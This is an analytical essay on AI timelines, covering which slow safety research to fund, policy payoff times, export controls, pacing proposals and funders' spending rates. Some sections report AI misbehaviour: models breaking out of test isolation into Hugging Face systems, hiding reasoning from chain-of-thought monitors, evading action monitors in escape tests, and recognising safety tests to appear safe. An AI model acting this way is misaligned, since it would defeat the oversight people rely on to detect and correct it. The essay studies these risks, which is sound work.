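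Evidence on the security goal is also discouraging. In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability, models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. The incident shows that a leading developer couldn't reliably contain its own models a few months before Hobbhahn's date, though it doesn't show that any model's weights escaped.

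A stopping condition is of little use unless the developer can stop a model quickly. 日本時事新聞 reports that in the September case, monitoring detected the problem within 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI has since built a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it uses in development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. That is less than the doubling Hobbhahn hoped developers would accept, but his figure was for keeping reasoning readable, not for monitoring. The 20% figure shows only that one company is willing to use noticeably more computing power for oversight.

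The most important assumption to check is that models' reasoning is readable, because this decides which branch of Hobbhahn's fork applies. Most leading models write out a "chain of thought" as they work. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called this a new but fragile opportunity to spot an intention to misbehave, and asked developers to consider how their design choices might damage it. The news was still good in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described models' poor control over what they wrote there as reassuring.

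The outlook was worse eight months later, when OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better basic training improves a model's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call these imperfect signs of how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent. Developers want better training anyway, so they are unlikely to avoid the problem without trying.

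On 2 December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some were weakening faster than they had expected. According to the Chinese report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working, while the best result from any model tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

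Recent models were also better at leaving things out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested what models can do under instruction and has no figures for how often they hide things unprompted, so the results don't show that models are concealing their plans. But developers can no longer assume that a model has to write down difficult reasoning. A harmful plan that needs no more thought than a 40-minute problem might not appear in the text at all.

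Hobbhahn's plan allows for this, since control becomes the main defence when reasoning stops being informative. But the change is gradual, and he gives no rule for when to switch. A company could set one in advance. For example, staff could stop treating a model's reasoning as their main evidence once the model can solve problems above a chosen difficulty without written working.

Switching may also help less than he hoped. In simulated tests, AISI told models to break out of a weakly protected environment while a monitor watched only their actions. Recent models got past the monitor more often than earlier ones had, though it still caught nearly all of the attempts that needed the most complicated steps. 凤凰网科技 adds that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them, which makes evaluations less trustworthy. Hobbhahn hoped that monitoring of reasoning,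 monitoring of actions and evaluations would compensate for one another's failures, but all three are getting weaker as models improve.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own. If a company found in 2027 that it could no longer tell whether its first AI researcher was scheming, three months would probably be too short to build and test a replacement for these methods.

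## Which slow research to keep funding

Hobbhahn put fundamental research in the second layer of his plan because he thought it too risky with two or three years left. Some safety research takes ten years or more, and a funder who expects AI in 2028 has to decide whether to keep funding it. That depends on how much the research would achieve if AI came late, and on whether an unfinished project would be worth anything if AI came early.

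### Four agendas that take many years

Researchers in "agent foundations" want a mathematical theory of what goals, concepts and decisions are in any mind, human or artificial. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), John Wentworth concentrates on "natural abstractions", summaries of the world that very different minds should all arrive at. In the standard example, a box of gas, collisions between molecules quickly magnify any uncertainty about their motion. After a short time, even a superintelligence would have only the gas's energy, volume and number of particles to base predictions on. If an AI's concepts are natural in this sense, researchers could find them inside the network, pick one that captures what people want, and make it the goal of the AI's planning.

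The work is slow because nobody knows what the next step is. Wentworth has one rigorous result to build on and spent 2025 looking for another. One reader objected that this fell well short of Wentworth's earlier estimate of how close the theory was. Wentworth still plans to stay with theory until very late. If timelines are short, AI would have to do some of the work, but people would still need to understand the subject well enough to tell progress from plausible rubbish.

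Fully reverse-engineering a neural network would let people read its complete algorithm and confirm that it contains no deception. This is difficult because networks store many concepts in the same neurons, and the best tools for separating those concepts leave errors that show no sign of going away. Networks also often compensate when a researcher disables one part, which hides what that part did.

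Formal guarantees would be proofs that a system stays within stated limits, such as a maximum probability of causing harm. Such a proof requires a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. For a power grid run by a neural network, that description has to combine software, physics and chance. No common mathematical language yet exists for all three, and the *Safeguarded AI* programme thesis (2026) proposes one. Its author, Nora Ammann, directs the programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research.

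Human intelligence enhancement would produce people who can solve problems that today's researchers can't. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets the goal at many people seven standard deviations above the average, a level expected in about one person in a trillion. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, its best-known advocate in AI safety, favours "reprogenetics", which means choosing or editing the genomes of future children. The children would need at least 15 or 20 years to grow up. Enhancing adults would avoid that wait, but Benson-Tilsen argues in *FAQ* (2026) that nobody has a method likely to work, and that the experiments would each take months or years and have to be done one after another. The idea is also very controversial because it is close to eugenics. One commenter on *New cause area*, a post proposing that effective altruists fund enhancement, worried that enhanced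 people could themselves be dangerous.

### The case for worlds 20 or 50 years away

Benson-Tilsen set out the general case in 2023, in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. Benson-Tilsen gave AGI a 3% to 10% chance of arriving within 10 to 15 years and a 40% to 45% chance in the 45 years after that, with a median around 2075, but admitted these were little more than guesses. They rested on the view that AGI still needs several deep ideas about intelligence, and that these come one after another from a few exceptional thinkers, so extra computers and staff hardly speed them up.

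Slow research can go unfunded even if every funder correctly believes that AGI will probably arrive within ten years. Each funder pays for the top few projects on its own list, all of them aimed at early arrival, and a project that would help in 30 years gets nothing. Researchers then stop proposing slow projects because they expect no money, and funders conclude that there are no good ones. A thousand planners would make the same mistake if they all planned for the period they weighted most heavily. Theory seems to have this problem, since the 2025 count of the field's technical staff included only about 12 theorists.

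Benson-Tilsen also argues that slow work can be valuable even if it will probably be too late. Suppose enhanced people would make the world safe and nothing else would. Then the outcome depends only on whether they or AGI come first, and getting them a year sooner is worth as much as delaying AGI by a year. If they would be ready in 40 years instead of 50, the reduction in risk equals the chance that AGI arrives during that decade. If AGI has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year, that is 0.95<sup>40</sup> − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about five percentage points.

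| Chance of AGI each year | Median wait | Risk removed by being ready in 40 years, not 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 5 points |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 1 point |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 0.01 points |
| Ord's broad distribution | 12 years | About 4 points |

Benson-Tilsen gives the 5% and 10% cases. The 20% case extends the same calculation, and Ord's row assumes that the 40% probability he gives to the period between 12 and 100 years from now is spread steadily more thinly over later years. A constant yearly chance is an odd assumption for short timelines, because a forecaster would learn nothing from 30 uneventful years. Ord's median is slightly earlier than in the 5% case, yet slow work keeps most of its value because his distribution has a long tail. Someone with a median of 2030 can therefore accept the argument, provided they still give a few per cent probability to the 2060s and 2070s.

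The table also assumes that enhancement would certainly work. If the chance were one in five, every figure would be a fifth as large, and a whole field would have to succeed to bring the date forward by ten years. Benson-Tilsen concedes that reprogenetics is almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years. The case for it therefore depends heavily on believing that alignment is extremely hard and that everyone dies if AGI comes in five years. For someone who thinks early alignment work has an even chance of success, that work has far more leverage under the logistic curve described earlier.

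A long pause in AI development would strengthen the case for funding slow research. Benson-Tilsen wants such a pause, but argues that it would be wasted unless people used it to make progress on something that ends the danger. Reprogenetics could do that during a pause of several decades, but not during the six months a company might accept.

### Leaving unfinished research to AI

Another reason to fund slow research applies even if AI comes early. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Vladimir Nesov, 2025) argues that people can give an incomplete agenda to the first AIs capable of research and tell them to finish it. Without such agendas, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about what to study. Each agenda that people develop far enough to explain gives them another option. Nesov was thinking particularly of agent foundations and decision theory, in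 contrast to AI control and language model interpretability, which are more likely to be useful soon.

Charbel-Raphaël, a commenter, agreed that half a paper on decision theory is better than nothing but guessed that short timelines still make this work about ten times less useful. Such work also takes time away from policy and the safety of current models. Suppose a slow project is worth one unit if AI comes late and a tenth of a unit if it comes early. At a 50% chance of early arrival, its expected value is 0.55, against 0.50 if the unfinished work were worthless, so handing over unfinished work adds little. At 90%, the hand-over nearly doubles the expected value, from 0.10 to 0.19. But to match a quick project that is equally useful in either case, the slow one would still have to be worth about five times as much if AI comes late.

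Charbel-Raphaël's next, more serious objection is that passing on a mistaken agenda could entrench bad ideas in research that moves too fast for people to correct. An agenda has no expected hand-over value if it is as likely to mislead as to help and the harm would be as large as the benefit. Researchers can reduce this danger by recording their failed attempts and doubts along with their results.

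Charbel-Raphaël also suspected motivated reasoning, since the argument supports theorists continuing what they already wanted to do. The argument may still be true, but it covers almost any half-finished research. Another commenter asked whether it also justified work on a speculative way of copying human brains into computers. Funders can't use the argument to tell a good agenda from a bad one, so somebody still has to make the case for each.

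Commenters on Nesov's post also disagreed about who would decide what the AIs work on. One thought that company leaders would, so an agenda they don't respect would make no progress. Another replied that outsiders could run their own projects on publicly available models. A third expected companies to stop selling their best models, or to sell them only to large customers. For theoretical research, access to models now looks like a bigger obstacle than cost. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 of computation at public prices, but at the time only OpenAI had the model.

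### Two agendas that changed course

In late 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on fully reverse-engineering networks and turned to problems it could test on current models. Timelines were only part of the reason. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team wanted its work to pay off within about ten years, and considered AGI in two to five years likely enough to make quick results especially valuable. But it said it would want faster feedback even if AGI were 20 years away. It also cited disappointing progress towards full reverse-engineering, and newer models whose behaviour was much more worth studying.

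The team's experience supports the complaint about progress. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which try to split a network's activity into separate, understandable features. Neel Nanda, the team's leader, says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that he learned little in the first half of that year, when the team was improving technical scores with no clear link to safety. The team learned more from later tests on practical tasks, which showed that the method was good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but worse than simpler tools when researchers already knew what they wanted to find.

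Anthropic provided the opposite example. Its Claude Sonnet 4.5 had appeared to misbehave in 0% of safety tests because it recognised them as tests. Without needing to understand the whole network, researchers weakened that recognition with an adjustment calculated from a single pair of prompts, and the rate rose to about 8%.

Critics think the new standard rules out the discoveries that matter most. One commenter on the announcement pointed out that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance what their theories would be good for, let alone within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from small steps. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that once projects have to beat simple methods on a measurable task, the projects that survive are those that scored well, whether or not they explained anything. Google DeepMind still calls full reverse-engineering "one bet among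 several" and doesn't want everyone to stop. Its advice is about where additional researchers should go, so it is a poor reason to cut the last few teams.

ARIA changed course more directly because of timelines. Its programme had planned to fund a team to build specialised AI for writing proofs. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that frontier models kept exceeding his expectations, so many of the abilities he wanted would probably arrive anyway. ARIA cancelled the selection just before applications closed and moved £18 million to mathematical tools that any AI could use. It also chose computer security as an early application, partly because results come faster there. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a further £22 million for eight projects testing whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware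 are secure.

Speed was only one of ARIA's reasons. Ammann adds that governments had become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should run only behind mathematically verified safeguards. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, which doesn't require that agreement. ARIA kept only the part of the programme that AI companies probably wouldn't supply for free, which is a sensible way to shorten any slow agenda.

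### What AI mathematics speeds up

The ten results in August 2026 show that AI can prove theorems that mathematicians had long failed to prove. They also weaken one of Benson-Tilsen's reasons for expecting long timelines. In *Do confident short timelines make sense*, a debate with the researcher Abram Demski, Benson-Tilsen cited AI's poor performance on truly novel tasks. Demski put the chance of rapidly self-improving general AI by 2029 at around 50%.

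Amdahl's law also limits how much time AI can save on theoretical agendas. Even if AI made proofs instant, a ten-year project would still take five years if proofs were half the work, and eight if they were a fifth. Agent foundations is probably closer to the second case. As *Agent foundations* explains, its researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study.

The mathematician David Bessis gives an example from established mathematics in *The fall of the theorem economy*. He knew at once that a certain theorem was true and would be straightforward to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding the definitions that made it easy to state. Even with ready-made problems, somebody has to decide what the question means. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who keeps a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, had to work out the most sensible version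 of the ambiguous ones (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

Proof checkers don't remove this difficulty. A checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from a formal statement, but not that the statement captures what the researcher meant. *AIProver* (2026) cites a test in which the best AI agent turned 61.8% of research-level statements into valid formal code, but kept the intended meaning for only 11.2% of all the statements. More than four-fifths of the valid translations therefore failed to keep the intended meaning. Better software around the model should help. *Turing Agent* (2026), a system built to keep the informal claim, the formal statement and the proof in agreement, verified several research-level results in theoretical computer science.

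In safety work, a mistranslated statement could be worse than a missing proof, because a company might rely on a guarantee that doesn't cover its AI. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will mainly have to check the specifications and assumptions. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues more broadly that the real product of mathematics is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs are only its residue. A verified firewall can be useful even if nobody follows the whole proof, but people can't use a theory of agency without understanding it, because they have to judge whether it describes the AI they are dealing with.

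AI should still shorten some of the conceptual work. Theorists test a definition by working out what follows from it, and they may need months to discover that a bad one fails. If AI can find the counterexample in an afternoon, they can try many more definitions in a year. Faster testing helps much less with relevance, since a definition can have elegant consequences and still describe no real system. Agendas held up by proving theorems could now take a fraction of the time that funders used to assume, but agent foundations might only go from ten years to six or seven, which is still too slow for 2028 timelines.

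### Keeping or dropping a project

Before cutting a slow project, a funder should ask what it would leave behind if it stopped halfway, whether AI could continue it, and what it would cost to restart.

| Agenda | Are partial results useful? | Can AI continue it? | Could it restart later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of agency | Mainly as directions for AI researchers | The proofs, yes; choosing definitions is doubtful | With difficulty, because so few people know it well |
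| Full reverse-engineering | Yes, as tools for studying models | Probably; agents already do some investigations | Fairly easily, since new models need new studies anyway |
| Formal guarantees | Yes, in secure software | Yes, if people check the specifications | Fairly easily, if the tools are public |
| Reprogenetics | For preventing disease, but hardly for AI risk | Some laboratory work, but children still have to grow up | Yes, but each lost year delays the result by about a year |

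Formal guarantees do best on all three questions, and ARIA's changes improved their answers. Funders can cut full reverse-engineering without much permanent loss. Theory costs little to maintain and would be hard to rebuild, so a funder should hesitate to close its last few groups even if new money goes elsewhere. Reprogenetics has almost no value for AI risk if AI arrives early, so a funder should pay for it only from the share of the budget meant for late arrival.

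Researchers who are counting on AI to finish a project should try a current model on part of it now. If the model misunderstands the problem, they should spend the next months writing a better explanation of the problem. If the model still fails with that explanation, the funder should value the project only for what people could finish without AI.

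## Policy for early and late arrival

Laws and treaties can take as long as basic research, and more money or faster computers do little to speed up a legislature. A policy's payoff time includes both the time to adopt it and the time from adoption until it changes what people do.

### How long policies take

A company can change its own rules in a day. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei called this an experiment rather than a permanent commitment.

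Executive action can take only weeks. On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's first essay calling for a slowdown, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the one-page accord calls for outside evaluators and board oversight but leaves the companies to police themselves. Executive action is also easy to undo. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI less than 15 months after Biden issued it.

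State laws take a year or two. California's transparency law for frontier developers, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, about a year after it was introduced, but its sponsor had already spent most of 2024 on a stricter bill that the governor vetoed.

The European Union is slower. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) describes the postponement of its duties for high-risk systems, which now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first set will start more than six and a half years after the proposal, and the second more than seven. Greenblatt's forecast implies about a 75% chance that the second set will start before AI R&D is fully automated. On the AI Futures Project's November forecast, a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive before the second set starts. These duties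 mostly cover uses such as hiring and credit, so they would do little to prevent a takeover even if they came early.

Negotiators can finish a treaty quickly after years of talks. They completed the text of the 1963 nuclear test ban in under two weeks, but talks had begun in 1958. So far the United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. New fields take longest to build. Ord recalls in the Forethought essay that ten years ago Allan Dafoe was trying to found "AI governance" as a field, and it now has hundreds of practitioners.

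| Policy | Rough payoff time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own rule | Days to weeks | The company can drop it |
| Executive action | Weeks to months | The next president can revoke it |
| State law | 1–2 years | Congress may override it |
| National or EU law | 2–7 years | The technology may have changed by then |
| Treaty | Several years | Each side has to be able to check the other |
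| New field or institution | About 10 years | Of little use if AI comes early |

The policies that can be adopted fastest are also the easiest to reverse, so a planner who wants protection in both 2027 and 2035 probably needs a company rule now and a law to replace it later. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Tolkien's slow-moving Treebeard. But governments move faster after a scare, and drafting a bill beforehand can shorten the wait for a law.

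### What the proposals of 2026 would need

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast that he found the letter very encouraging, especially since OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. But development won't slow unless somebody builds the tools, such as ways to check what a rival's chips are doing, and governments then agree to use them.

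Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But with today's models, he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law that would require companies at or near the frontier to assess the risks before training a new model or using it internally, accept outside testing, and give evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government could block models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help improve later ones, and an agency could lengthen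 the wait.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how much time the waits would buy:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI R&D | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| A 60-to-90-day wait, required by law | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

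These are medians with wide uncertainty. Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, but Lifland's model suggests this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues.

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach the critical level of capability. Six waits would add 84 days if all research stopped during each one, but staff would carry on with the previous model, so Lifland's four weeks is more realistic.

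Lifland's figures for the legal wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, but neither is likely. Congress can't pass such a law by January, and Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might make many small improvements that each stay below the threshold. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI will be able to do the research in 2027, a law that took effect in 2028 would slow only the progress after that point.

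The wait also uses up some of the American lead over China, which Amodei says is rarely more than six to twelve months. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would therefore use about 30% to 80% of it. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which the United States can't sustain without a deal with China. Lifland would therefore pause AI R&D as soon as possible, negotiate, and resume slowly if China refused. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Much of this disagreement is about whether one or two extra years are enough to learn how to align superintelligence.

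The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. According to a November 2026 article in *Reason*, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Reason* objects that the bill's definitions would make today's AI illegal.

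Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, as Parekh points out, but Trump has promised not to "stifle" AI, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Unless Trump changes his mind, the full ban probably can't become law before 2029, and the years before then carry 44% of the weight under Levin's multipliers. Casar's narrower ban on AI that builds better AI is more likely to become law in time, though it faces the same veto.

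### The regulatory capture objection

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, had already complained that Amodei's talk of the "frontier" protects Anthropic from competitors. Tests and audits cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, and the large companies will help design them. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the plan was received coolly outside Anthropic.

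The details of the plan count against the objection. Its rules apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and the wait applies to whoever has the best model. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei opposing any federal law that would block most stricter state rules or shield companies from lawsuits, and both positions could cost Anthropic money. However, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement. Investors may have expected the plan to protect Anthropic from competition, but one morning's trading is weak evidence.

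The power to block models is easier to abuse, because officials could use it against a company they dislike. This risk is more worrying the later AI arrives. A licensing system that favours three companies does limited damage over two years, but could determine who controls the technology if it lasts until 2040. Legislators who want rules quickly but think AI may come late could make the rules expire every few years unless Congress renews them.

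### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Unlike *AI 2027*, it recommends the course it describes, which it calls Plan A. The alternatives are racing ahead (Plan D), slowing down by a few months while keeping a lead over China (Plan C), combining Plan C with efforts to hold China back by anything from export controls to sabotage (Plan B), and shutting everything down (Plan S).

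Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint regulatory regime the plan's linchpin. In the Lawfare interview, Kokotajlo explains that the countries that make AI chips would send all new ones to data centres that inspectors from several countries can monitor. Some centres would only answer customers' questions, and slow connections between their chips would make them very inefficient for training. The others would do research and training, and would publish all their work. Outside scientists could then check whether a training method was safe, and companies in other countries could copy it, which would spread power more widely.

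The deal would become dangerous if it collapsed after some years, because the world might by then have 100 times as much computing power as when the deal began. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times the computing power makes research about three times as fast, so 100 times would make it about ten times as fast. A step from automated research to superintelligence that would have taken a year at the start of the deal might then take five weeks. Plan A proposes building the new data centres so that the other side can destroy them if the deal breaks down.

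Plan A's calendar now looks too slow. In the scenario, nothing important happens until the winner of the 2028 election makes the deal, so the plan can't start before 2029. According to the AI Futures Project's November forecasts, AI could well beat top experts at virtually everything before then. Lifland's call for an immediate pause partly addresses this problem, since a pause would buy time to negotiate. Kokotajlo also regrets leaving serious domestic rules out of the early years of the scenario. He now thinks China is more likely to agree if America has already started restraining its own companies.

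### Preparing for a later arrival

If AI arrives in 2035 or later, policy in other countries matters much more. Taylor estimates that China is three times as likely to gain a decisive lead in 2035 as in 2027. Officials and scientists in Beijing would therefore make more of the important decisions, and people who want to influence those decisions need years to learn Chinese and earn trust.

Middle powers could also become more important. Plan A might use inspectors from countries such as Singapore and Switzerland, and it needs cooperation from the countries that supply chipmaking equipment. These governments could start training inspectors and testing models now. That would help a little if a deal came suddenly in 2028, and a lot if serious negotiations began in 2032.

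Supporting junior politicians is a similar bet. Alex Bores joined New York's state assembly in January 2023, and the governor signed his AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Scott Wiener entered California's senate in 2016 and took almost nine years to get SB 53 signed. At those speeds, a candidate first elected in November 2028 might produce a law between about 2032 and 2038. Greenblatt places most decision importance after 2032, so supporting such candidates could be very valuable. But it is a poor use of money for anyone who expects the outcome to be settled by 2029.

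Society will have to adapt even if governments slow AI down. Rodriguez and Cox point out that Plan A still involves extremely fast economic growth, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. Governments would need other ways to provide incomes and raise taxes, and legislators rarely rebuild either system in a year. Stronger defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases can help sooner, because each repair is useful as soon as it is finished.

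### Export controls before and after 2030

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Amodei wants to keep the restrictions while negotiating with China, and he supports three bills to tighten them. The argument for restrictions if AI arrives early is that American companies can slow down for longer without losing their lead if China has fewer chips.

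Ord worries that by 2035 the controls may have backfired by pushing China to build up its own chip industry. He says the White House considered this when it drafted the controls, but was focused on shorter timelines.

There is evidence for both halves of the argument. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Moonshot expected the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. At least one leading Chinese developer therefore still seems to depend on American chips four years after the controls began. But within a year of the first controls, Huawei was selling a phone with an advanced chip made in China. The phone is only limited support for Ord, because the Chinese manufacturer had produced chips of that generation before October 2022, and Beijing had set targets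 for making its own chips in 2015. Nobody can observe how fast China's chip industry would have grown without the controls.

In a simple model, the controls at first cut China's computing power to a third of what it would have been, but make it grow faster each year than it otherwise would. They begin to help China once the extra growth has made up the loss, after *t* years, where (1 + extra growth)<sup>*t*</sup> = 3.

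| Extra growth each year | Time until the controls help China | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22.5 years | 2045 |
| 10% | 11.5 years | 2034 |
| 20% | 6 years | 2028 |

The verdict also depends on leverage. Suppose the controls do good until the end of 2032 and equal harm afterwards. Greenblatt's figures place 40% of decision importance in the good period and 60% in the bad one, which makes the controls a mistake. Levin's multipliers change the split to 68% and 32%, which makes the controls worthwhile. Two officials who agree completely about Chinese chips could therefore vote differently because they disagree about leverage.

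Lifting the controls in 2032 wouldn't undo the damage, because the Chinese factories would remain. Those factories would also make a deal like Plan A harder to verify, since inspectors would have to track two supply chains instead of one. This is a good reason to use the controls as a bargaining tool while they still hurt China.

### The case against long delay

Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 with it if medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the choice is between launching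 now and never, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The more realistic choice is how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. A life expectancy of 40 years means that about 2.5% of people die each year. Another year's wait is therefore worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of success by more than about 2.5% of its current value. Starting from a 50% risk of catastrophe, Bostrom's assumptions give these waits:

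| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9 years | 19% |
| 50% | 4 years | 3% |
| 90% | Under 2 years | 1% |

If safety improves very slowly, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it improves very fast, a short wait is enough. In most of the cases Bostrom examines, the best delay is less than ten years.

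By this standard, Plan A's delay from 2030 to 2040 could be too long. Even if launching in 2040 were perfectly safe, the delay would justify ten years of ordinary deaths only if launching in 2030 carried a risk of more than about 21%. Many supporters of Plan A think the risk is higher. The weaker AI available during the delay might also cure diseases, and Bostrom agrees that a large fall in the death rate would justify waiting much longer.

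The larger objection is that the calculation leaves out future generations. Extinction would prevent those lives, so someone who counts them would accept a long delay for even a small reduction in risk. Bostrom made that argument himself in 2003 but leaves it aside here.

He also prefers a pause that is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his cases, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then wait a few months or years before deploying it, because researchers should learn fastest once they have the actual system to study. In some cases he would even speed up the work to reach AGI. The plan depends on developers being able to keep a finished AGI safely undeployed. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal tests, which suggests that some of the danger comes before deployment.

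### Which policies work whatever the date

Outside evaluators, incident reporting and protection against theft are useful whether AI arrives in 2027 or 2035, and little is lost by adopting them if it arrives late. They also make a later pause easier to verify. But policies that are safe to adopt at any date tend to be modest. Kokotajlo says the transparency law in his scenario matters but does not stop the race.

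Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, makes the bolder claim that a pause is worth seeking whatever one's timelines. A pause adds time whether two years are left or twenty, and a campaign has to begin well before it succeeds, but the value of the added time depends on when the pause happens. Amodei's bacteria comparison implies that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little, though it could still have given governments time to prepare. Bostrom adds that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. Work could also move to military programmes or less careful countries.

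Chips would keep improving during a pause that only stops AI research. Suppose the pause lasts two years and computing power triples each year. By Kokotajlo's rule of thumb, research would restart about three times as fast with nine times the computing power, and a takeoff that would have lasted a year would last four months. Superintelligence would still arrive 16 months later than without the pause, but people would have much less time to react during the takeoff. A pause that also limits chips avoids most of this problem, though it needs far more international cooperation.

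Elmore's claim therefore holds better for campaigning for a pause than for deciding when the pause should start. Legislators could pass a law now that begins a pause when a model fails agreed safety tests or can do most AI research by itself. Bostrom's own model of safety testing supports the same approach, with launches soon after good results and long delays after bad ones. Such a law would do little harm if AI came in 2040, as long as someone kept the tests up to date.

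## How fast funders should spend

Funders of this research and campaigning have to decide when to spend their money. A funder with a billion dollars for AI safety could give it all away in 2027, or invest it and have nearly two billion to give away in 2035. If AI arrives in 2030, the invested money would come too late to achieve anything.

### The case for patient giving

The economist Philip Trammell has made the best-known case for waiting, or "patient philanthropy". Most people would rather have a benefit now than later, so borrowers have to pay investors to wait. A philanthropist who cares as much about people in 2076 as about people today loses nothing by waiting and still collects that payment. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, money grows elevenfold in 50 years. Even a patient funder should discount the future a little, because a war might destroy the fund or later trustees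 might misuse it, but the best spending rate is still very low. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) cites earlier estimates of just over 1% of capital a year.

The chance that AI arrives first works like a much higher discount rate. Suppose money can do nothing for AI safety once AI is here. The funder then loses whatever is left in the fund that year, just as if a thief had taken it. If returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of a year's spending adds the same amount of good, the best share of the fund to spend each year is

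share = 1 − (1 − *d*) × (1 − *h*)

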